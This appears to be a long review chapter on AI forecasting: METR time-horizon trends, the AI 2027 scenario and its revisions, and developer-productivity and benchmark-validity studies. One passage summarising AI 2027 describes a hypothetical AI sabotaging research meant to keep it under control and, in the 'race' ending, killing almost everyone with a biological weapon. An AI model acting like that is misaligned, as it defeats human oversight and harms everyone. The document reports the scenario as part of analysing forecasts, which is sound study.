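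The Opus 4.6 figures come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written after Cotra joined METR, and the Mythos interval comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The first three rows are slightly too high because of a curve-fitting mistake that METR (2026) described in March 2026. Correcting it lowered recent horizons by up to 20 percent, and Opus 4.6 dropped from about 14.5 hours to 12.

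Mythos was the last system in this series. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November 2026. It adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but AI remained weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding.

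### From a doubling time to a forecast for 2027

If the current horizon is H₀ and it doubles every d months, the horizon after m months is H₀ × 2^(m/d). The table starts from o3's two-hour horizon in April 2025.

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6.6 hours | 22 hours | 48 hours |
| 4 months | 16 hours | 128 hours | 512 hours |
| 3 months | 32 hours | 512 hours | 3,250 hours |

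All three rates have some support in METR's data. By the end of 2027, AI would be able to finish tasks that take a person a little over a working week at the slowest rate, three working months at the middle rate, and more than a year and a half at the fastest. The forecasts differ so widely because the difference between the rates compounds. An error in the starting point matters less. If o3's true horizon was four hours, each later milestone would arrive only one doubling time sooner.

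The forecast in the four-month row has been the most accurate so far. METR published its estimate of at least 16 hours for Mythos about a year after o3's release. The seven-month trend would have given 6.6 hours by then, which is below the lower end of the interval for Mythos.

Kwa and colleagues extended the trend to estimate when AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The data since 2019 gave an 80 percent interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030, while the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 gave a date around 2027. These estimates account only for measurement noise. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of the uncertainty to possible changes in the trend and to differences between their tasks and ordinary work.

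Cotra's earlier forecasts, based on computing power, predicted progress that was too slow, and she made a similar error with time horizons. In January 2026 she expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. She based this on the long-run trend, adjusted up slightly for the recent speed-up. After the Opus 4.6 result a few weeks later, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

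### Too few long tasks

Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them, and the rest have estimated lengths. Only five tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Measurements were uncertain even before systems reached that range. METR (2026) had put Opus 4.5's horizon at four hours and 49 minutes on the original tasks, but a METR researcher wrote, "I really have no idea" whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

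*How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were in the range that mattered for the leading systems at the time, so a company could raise its system's horizon by training on similar ones. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies already train for, and solving one or two more raised the horizon significantly. This training could make METR's results a poor guide to other work even if the companies didn't intend to influence them.

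The lack of long tasks makes the newest horizons imprecise, but it doesn't suggest that the progress was illusory. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. When a system can do most of the hardest tasks available, the data can't rule out a much longer horizon, so the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 reached 66 hours.

### Timings from people new to the code

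METR's contractors had not seen the code before starting each task, while most professionals work on projects they know. When METR timed people on repairs to its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. AI systems performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. A two-hour horizon might therefore correspond to a job that an experienced maintainer finishes in 7 to 24 minutes. METR accepts this and recommends comparing the AI system to a new employee or a freelancer.

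If the exaggeration is about the same for short and long tasks, it does not affect the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with several changes to the human timings. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. However, METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, who would finish them faster. This could distort the doubling time too, and the public data aren't enough to test for it.

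The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI. Difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The two statisticians do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

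Leading systems crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a one-hour horizon in early 2025. Some of the speed-up since 2023 may therefore come from the scale. But over the following year the horizon grew from one hour to about 12, entirely above that stretch, doubling every three to four months.

### Software tasks with automatic scoring

A program can check the results of every task in the set, which is rarely possible in ordinary work. Automatic checking also makes these tasks well suited to reinforcement learning, in which an AI system improves by trial and error, so progress on them may be unusually fast.

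Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection by rating their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the work. AI systems did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks. On another benchmark, made from real problems in public software projects, the horizon doubled faster, about every 70 days. The researchers suspect that this overstates the pace because the benchmark's time estimates were too low for the easiest problems. METR later found exponential trends in other subjects too, though the length of tasks AI could finish varied widely between them.

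This evidence is reassuring about the direction of the trend, but even METR's messier tasks were scored automatically. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated METR horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times as long as the horizons on the companies' own work. The METR horizons were estimated from Epoch Capabilities Index scores, so the exact ratios are doubtful. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, real work would trail the benchmark by about five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would be a more serious problem for forecasts because horizons on real work would then double more slowly.

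### The gap between 50 and 80 percent

An employer would seldom accept work that is wrong half the time. The 80 percent horizons in the original paper were four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizons. When METR first tested GPT-5, it estimated a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent. LEAP's horizon forecasts use the 80 percent standard.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple explanation for the gap. If a system had the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its chance of success would halve each time the task grew by a fixed length. Its 80 percent horizon would then be about a third of its 50 percent horizon. METR measured a wider gap, probably because tasks of equal length differ greatly in how hard they are for AI.

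The 80 percent and 50 percent horizons have nearly the same doubling time, 204 and 207 days. A forecaster who needs 80 percent reliability can therefore use the 50 percent trend and add a delay. If the horizons differ by a factor of five and double every seven months, the delay is about 16 months. Nobody has shown that this works for much higher reliability. On the curve in the earlier example, the 99 percent horizon would be 36 seconds, and METR says it would need many more very short tasks to measure that level accurately.

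### No agreed horizon for automating a job

To turn a time horizon into a forecast about jobs, someone has to choose the task length at which AI could do the work. Kwa and colleagues chose one month, partly because new employees often become productive after about that long. METR says an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could automate every job with an eight-hour day, since most jobs involve other people, knowledge of earlier work and results that a program can't score.

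Cotra doubts that very long horizons mean much. An hour-long task such as debugging one failing test is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a team can easily divide a month-long project. A year-long project may be little more than a series of tasks lasting a few weeks each. If so, AI systems that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size by dividing the work among themselves. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might be a two-month task.

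A forecast's date depends about as much on the threshold chosen as on the trend. If the horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, it would reach 80 hours in about 9 months, one working month in about 14 and a 2,000-hour working year in about 28. *AI 2027* used horizons in this way to estimate when coding would be fully automated.

### Exponential growth or something faster

In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. Some forecasters expect superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one is 10 percent shorter, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

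An AI system that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, as Kwa and colleagues note. If Cotra is right that long projects divide into shorter tasks, the last doublings of the horizon before that point should be easier than the earlier ones. AI that speeds up AI research could also make them easier.

METR found that an exponential curve fitted the task lengths of systems released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. But most of the recent speed-up came after that month. GPT-5 provided another test in August 2025, with a horizon of 25 minutes at 80 percent success. In the discussion under *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one reader called this strong evidence against the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*, which reached four hours by the end of the year. The result counts against that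 curve, but a gentler superexponential one could still be right.

The growth rate may also have risen only once, around 2024, when companies began to train reasoning models with large amounts of reinforcement learning. A single increase would explain the shorter doubling times without continuing acceleration. If companies cannot keep expanding that training at the same pace, growth could slow again.

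Current measurements cannot show whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking. Starting from 16 hours, a constant four-month doubling time gives 128 hours after a year, and the superexponential example gives about 170. The upper end of the confidence interval for Mythos is more than six times the lower end, so measurements this imprecise cannot detect that difference. After two years the curves give about 1,000 and 6,700 hours, which even a rough measurement could distinguish.

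To distinguish them sooner, METR would need to see whether several successive doublings took less time on an unchanged set of tasks, with reliable human timings for the longest tasks. Having three people each complete just one 500-hour task would take 1,500 hours, more than half of the 2,529 hours of human work behind the original paper.

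## April 2025 to August 2026: The AI 2027 scenario and its revisions

A few weeks after METR published its time-horizon trend, a small research group called the AI Futures Project released *AI 2027*. In this scenario, AI companies fully automate programming in early 2027 and within about a year build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Almost a million people visited the project's web page in the first few weeks. The scenario is easier to check than most forecasts of AGI because the authors published the model behind their dates and later graded the scenario against events.

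### How the authors wrote it

The five authors were Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Eli Lifland, who ranks first in a RAND forecasting programme; Thomas Larsen; Romeo Dean; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, Lifland recalled writing the first version in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. The team wrote the story up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and did it again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis, and comments from more than 100 people.

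Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In it he correctly predicted $100 million training runs, sweeping export controls on AI chips, and models that reason step by step. He also got many things wrong, such as how effective AI propaganda would be.

Lifland thinks a story that always chooses the most likely next event would be too calm. If something dramatic has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, the best guess for any single month is that it won't happen, but the chance of at least one such event in the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 is 63 percent. AI 2027 aims to get the main points right and accepts that many details are improbable. Lifland remembers giving the particular goals that AI develops in the story only about a 10 or 20 percent chance.

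### From coding agents to superintelligence

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, with its rivals three to nine months behind.

| Period | Events in the scenario |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Companies sell AI agents as personal assistants, but the agents are unreliable and few people use them. Coding agents save some programmers hours or days. |
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain builds the largest data centres ever and trains Agent-1 with 200 times GPT-4's compute. |
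| 2026 | AI speeds up OpenBrain's software research by a factor of 1.5 early in the year and 1.9 by the end. |
| Early 2027 | China steals OpenBrain's leading model. AI takes over all coding around March. |
| Rest of 2027 | AI automates the rest of AI research and improves itself faster and faster. |
| 2028 onward | Superintelligent AI designs robots and factories, which build more of both. |

In the scenario, as Alexander summarizes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI passes the human level around mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. By then OpenBrain's staff have found signs that their AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control. A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down, and the scenario has two endings. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon.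 In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design and humans survive. The authors thought the race ending more likely. They also tried to write a version in which people had ample time to make the AI safe, but could not find one that seemed realistic.

### What the authors claimed about 2027

When the project began, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027. The authors define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. The authors kept 2027 in the story because it was still the single most likely year and rewriting around a later date would have taken a lot of work.

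Many readers missed the distinction. The most detailed criticism was *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, a blog post by the computational physicist titotal (2025). Titotal pointed out that 2027 was no author's median forecast, but that the scenario's gripping story and sophisticated-looking graphs had led people to treat it as rigorous research and even base life decisions on it. Lifland replied that the web page had been carefully worded. It described the scenario as one of many possible futures and compared the forecasting task to predicting how a third world war would go.

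The confusion grew when the authors revised their forecasts. In January 2026, newspapers including *The Guardian* reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date for the destruction of humanity. Lifland explained in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the reports had compared the old mode with new medians. By that comparison, Kokotajlo's AGI date had moved almost four years, from 2027 to the end of 2030, while his median had moved about two and a half years. Lifland's own median had moved from 2031 to the start of 2035.

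The critics have the stronger argument about presentation. Kokotajlo and Lifland put a single year in the title, called the scenario their "best guess", and didn't add a note about the mode to the introduction until November 2025. Lifland concedes that they did not report their old medians prominently. But it was wrong to say they had been confident of 2027, because even Kokotajlo thought AGI would probably come later.

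### The 2025 model

The dates came with a separate model, which Lifland and Jurkovic built with the forecasting company FutureSearch (*Timelines Forecast*, 2025). It estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning AI that can do all the coding work of an AI company's best engineer, 30 times as fast and much more cheaply. The forecast assumed no catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious disruption to supplies.

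One version of the model extended METR's 80 percent time horizon, starting from 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Nikola Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of a month and a half, while Lifland thought it would need a horizon of ten years. Lifland gave a 45 percent chance to exponential growth, 45 percent to superexponential growth with each doubling 10 percent shorter than the last, and 10 percent to slower growth. The model then shortened the time until a superhuman coder because AI would speed up AI research.

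The authors' preferred version began with RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR. It estimated when AI would match the best human on these tasks, extended the time horizon from there to a lower threshold, and then added about two years for skills the tasks don't test, such as working on very large programs.

The strongest objection from titotal was to the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, n doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, which is less than 45 months for any number of doublings. The table applies this formula to both thresholds, counting a year as 2,000 working hours and excluding any help from AI with the research.

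| Starting horizon and threshold | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 10 years | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

The last row uses a deliberately absurd assumption: if AI in 2025 could manage only tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds, the date would move by eight months. With this curve, the forecast depends far more on the assumed 10 percent than on what AI could do at the time, and the original model included no uncertainty about that number.

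Other objections concerned the model's fit to past data. Running it backwards implied that AI research in 2025 was going 66 percent faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup from AI was 3 to 30 percent. In the preferred version, the authors fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates they had chosen by judgment. A graph that the authors shared widely as the scenario's time-horizon forecast did not come from the model. titotal also drew six curves through METR's data, each with a plausible explanation, and their forecasts for superhuman coders ranged from less than a year away to never.

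Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal a $500 bounty, agreed that the graph was unrepresentative and dropped one of their arguments for faster growth. They still thought forecasters had to include important factors even without data on them, and that their model was the best available. A revised version, with medians of 2029 and 2030, still gave a 25 to 40 percent chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* defends Kokotajlo and Lifland on one point, arguing that titotal demanded too close a match with past data.

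The technical criticisms were largely right, and they show the model was weak evidence for any particular year. But they don't make 2027 implausible, since several of titotal's own curves reached Jurkovic's threshold by then.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the project replaced its old model with the AI Futures Model, which covers the path to superintelligence in three stages. The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder. A leading AI company with an Automated Coder would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, originally based on the time horizon, and when developers will have that much. Unlike an extrapolation by calendar date, it therefore allows for slower growth in chips and staff later on.

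In the second stage, AI automates research judgment, which the authors call "research taste". Researchers with good judgment choose more informative experiments, so they make more progress with the same computing power. Even a company with unlimited free programmers would need to decide what to test.

The third stage is the acceleration after AI has taken over research. Better AI does more research, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months and also doubles the amount of research AI can do. If the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the first, it takes 4.5 months, and progress speeds up. If it needs 2.5 times as much, it takes 7.5 months, and progress slows. Nobody has measured how much more research each doubling needs when AI does its own research, so the third stage is the most speculative.

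The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, mostly because the authors now expected AI to speed up research much less before it could do all the coding. The old forecast had depended heavily on this speedup; titotal found that the median date in Lifland's simulations was four years later without it.

### Revisions in 2026

The forecasts soon moved back towards earlier dates. These are the two authors' medians for an Automated Coder:

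| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change. METR's new task set showed faster growth, and new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the 80 percent horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

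Cutting the required horizon to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at the new rate of four months per doubling. If ten more doublings were needed, shortening each from 5.5 months to 4 would save another 15 months. In the full model, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so the real effects were smaller, but either change could move the forecast date by many months. The shorter doubling time reflected new measurements, while the lower threshold reflected one person's judgment of one new system.

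In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added ranges to the forecasts. Kokotajlo gave an 80 percent chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland's 80 percent range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Brendan Halstead, who had joined the forecasting team, had a median of January 2029. The update also clarified that these dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Previous updates had not made this clear, so the August figures may not be strictly comparable with those from January and April. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the forecasts earlier again.

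### Extrapolating the uplift from AI

By August the authors had lost some confidence in time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs or how sharply the trend will bend upwards. They preferred a new measure, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so their simplest model assumes that the gain, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially:

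months until Automated Coder = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Here u is the uplift now, U is the uplift at which AI counts as an Automated Coder, and d is the time the gain takes to double. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. The next table changes one input at a time.

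| Input changed | Doublings needed | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now is 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 7 months | 4.25 | 30 | February 2029 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 10 | 3.2 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

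The threshold affects the date least. Raising it from 10 to 32 delays the date by nine months, whereas different estimates of the present uplift move it by 20 months. The date is May 2027 if the optimistic values for the present uplift and the doubling time are both right, and June 2030 if both pessimistic values are.

The present uplift is also hard to measure. A METR study of developers found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thinks is too low, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. Kokotajlo settled on 2. The doubling time comes from the same kind of survey, in which Anthropic employees' estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain above 1 therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's newest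 model at the time, was ahead of the company's usual trend. Kokotajlo raised it to five, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but this would not affect the doubling time if they always exaggerated by the same factor. For example, if the true gain was always half of what they reported, it still grew twelvefold. If they exaggerated more as the seven months went on, though, the true doubling time was longer, and the survey cannot rule that out.

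The full model combines uplift with two other ways of estimating what an Automated Coder needs, one based on time horizons and one on company revenue. Lifland and colleagues were surprised that all three gave similar dates and found this somewhat encouraging. The agreement is modest support for those dates at best, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and already had dates in mind. Kokotajlo says he chose his inputs without first working out the results, but Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift estimates.

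### Grading the scenario

The authors also compared real progress with the scenario using a pace multiplier, which is the time a quantity took to reach its present value in the scenario divided by the time that has actually passed. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* appeared. Leading companies in the scenario reached $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months later, but OpenAI took until October, about six months. This gives a multiplier of between a third and a half, and the authors' figure for company value was 0.44.

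*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by the AI Futures Project in February 2026, put overall progress in 2025 at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, and most measures of computing power were on pace, although the largest training run had probably not grown since February 2025. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted a score of 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. The 80 percent time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027. Measured against the faulty graph that titotal had criticised, it grew at only 0.66 times the predicted pace, so the graph's error affected the grade as well as the presentation.

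Uplift to AI research had the lowest multiplier, 0.17. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo and Lifland explained that it was so low mainly because they had changed their minds about the starting point. If the scenario had uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.4 over ten months, and actual uplift rose by the same amount from 1.02 to 1.22, then after ten months it would only have reached the level the scenario predicted after one, giving a multiplier of 0.1. A low multiplier can therefore reflect a lower starting point rather than slower growth, though either delays the milestones.

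The 65 percent figure also depends on how the authors average. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power. Averaging over all 15 gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. The authors instead averaged within categories first, which gave 58 to 66 percent, because they consider computing power a less direct sign of progress than what AI can do. That is a reasonable choice, but it gives more influence to uplift, the quantity they knew least about. The choice of average moves the scenario's central events, which fill the year 2027, by many months:

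| Pace multiplier | Start of the 2027 events | End |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

These dates assume a constant pace. The authors expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved their own estimate from the 65 percent row to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

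By August 2026 their grade had risen to between 70 and 90 percent. Some of the rise was real, since company valuations had caught up with the scenario by the spring. But the authors had also dropped the predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, where AI had done badly, so the two grades don't measure quite the same thing. They calculated that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75 percent of the scenario's pace.

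The scenario's account of mid-2026 was less accurate than its account of coding. China had not merged its AI companies' efforts into a national project, and a survey showed no rise in how much the public thought about AI, which the authors called their biggest error. The top American company's lead was also smaller than the three to nine months in the scenario, and in February the authors estimated it at no more than two months.

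One reader at Second Thoughts argued that *AI 2027* combines two stories, one of steady progress until early 2027 and one of a sudden leap, and that the first coming true would be little evidence for the second. Every grade so far concerns the first story. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually because of practical difficulties in each workplace could have predicted much the same benchmark scores for 2025 and 2026. Lifland thinks some evidence will distinguish the two views before the leap if researchers look carefully, but he agrees that it may not be obvious.

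### FutureSearch's rival forecast

FutureSearch helped build the 2025 model but disagreed with its partners about the result. Schwarz reported in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* that the group's median forecast for the arrival of superhuman coders was 2033, compared with 2028 for Jurkovic and 2030 for Lifland. FutureSearch's forecasters expected research bottlenecks, government intervention and the pull of ordinary commercial products to slow AI companies down.

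During 2025 the other three forecasters all moved their dates later, towards FutureSearch's, but in early 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), published in April, then moved the company's forecast from 2032, the year it now gives for its original view, to 2031. The author still thought it unlikely that an AI company would widely use superhuman coders by March 2027.

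The author changed their mind mostly because the news so closely resembled the story. In the scenario, Agent-1 becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code. Anthropic reported the same of Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software. The company at first gave only about 40 organisations access to the model, and a later model in the scenario is also withheld from the public. The political parallels are looser. In the scenario, OpenBrain and the US government grow steadily closer, whereas the Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic and then tried to blacklist the company for refusing some uses of its models.

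FutureSearch admits that nobody can count how many details of a story came true, and a reader looking for resemblances will find them more easily than misses. The hacking prediction is still impressive because AI 2027 predicted both the ability and its cause a year in advance. The clearest mismatch was China. In the scenario, it steals OpenBrain's model and drives the race, but by April 2026 it had done so little publicly that FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the country's importance.

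## Mid-2025 to 2026: The gap between test scores and useful work

Forecasts based on coding uplift depend on how much AI currently speeds up programmers, and the first careful measurement showed a slowdown. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to do their work when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. At the time, AI systems were already scoring well on tests of software repair.

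### METR's trial of experienced developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 open-source developers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. On average, the developers had five years' experience with their projects, which had 1.1 million lines of code. They listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. They finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden.

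Earlier studies had often counted lines of code or completed tasks, which can rise even when developers do no more useful work. METR avoided this problem by fixing the list of jobs before the coin flip. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and two of Anthropic's Claude models.

| Estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
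| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, though the developers thought it had taken 80. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent.

The setting was also unusual because the programmers knew their projects thoroughly, and the slowdown was larger on the jobs they knew best. Becker and colleagues warn that AI could still greatly speed up someone starting a new project or working on unfamiliar code. The trial is stronger evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them than that AI slowed programmers in general. It also led Kokotajlo and Lifland to lower the starting estimate of uplift they used in *AI 2027*, according to a discussion on the AI Futures Project blog.

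### The 2026 follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. According to METR (2026), the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less, which means they worked about 1.2 and 1.04 times as fast. Both confidence intervals include the possibility of no effect.

METR thinks both figures are too low because the study was missing some developers and tasks. Some developers wouldn't join a study that made them do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

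Withholding a few such jobs can hide most of AI's effect. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour jobs on which AI makes no difference, and two 20-hour jobs that AI cuts to two hours each. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, an uplift of 2.8. If she submits only the eight short jobs, the trial measures an uplift of 1.

A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to adjust for the missing jobs and developers. It raised the estimated overall speedup from 6 percent to 20 percent, using values chosen to favour high speedups. Any such correction requires guessing about jobs that nobody timed. The recorded times also became less reliable, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

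The follow-up makes the 19 percent slowdown out of date as a description of AI's effect on programmers, but it doesn't establish a large speedup, and the 1.2 figure comes from only ten people. METR is redesigning its experiments because this method works less well as developers become more reluctant to work without AI.

### Why high scores overstate usefulness

At the time of the first trial, leading AI systems could solve 40 to 52 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark has 500 real problems from public software projects. An AI system writes a fix for each problem, and a program checks the fix with tests that the system cannot see.

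Some of those problems and their solutions were in the models' training data, a fault called contamination. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark for this reason, as it explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only the ID number of one problem, recited details of the problem and its solution, including the exact line numbers to change. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 also reproduced solutions from memory.

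The benchmark had a second fault that lowered scores. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model often failed and found that 59 percent had serious flaws, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. These flaws affected about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a system that had not memorized the answers could hardly score above 84 percent. *AI 2027* had predicted 85 percent by mid-2025.

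Developers can also tune a system to a benchmark by correcting the particular weaknesses it exposes. GPT-5 often lost marks for formatting errors on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, so Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) wrote instructions telling it to check the layout of its documents. Experts then preferred its work to a professional's 5 percentage points more often, though the underlying model hadn't changed. Those instructions would probably help ordinary customers too, but a score obtained with them overstates what people get without them.

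Fast gains on a benchmark are hard to interpret. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, while others let incomplete solutions pass. The audit did not determine how much of the rise came from tuning.

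Automatic scoring can also miss poor quality. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, to review 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. Their reasons included poor style, breaking other code, and failing to fix the problem.

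The maintainers were strict with people as well, accepting only 68 percent of the human solutions that their projects had adopted. METR allowed for this by dividing each AI system's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a rate of 34 percent counted as 50. After this adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were still 24 percentage points lower than the automatic scores. But the AI systems had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review.

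Missing context was one likely cause of the slowdown in METR's first trial. Developers reported that AI did not use important unwritten knowledge about their projects, such as why earlier contributors made certain choices. Benchmark problems usually come with everything needed to solve them, but on a real project, explaining the background to an AI system can take longer than making the change.

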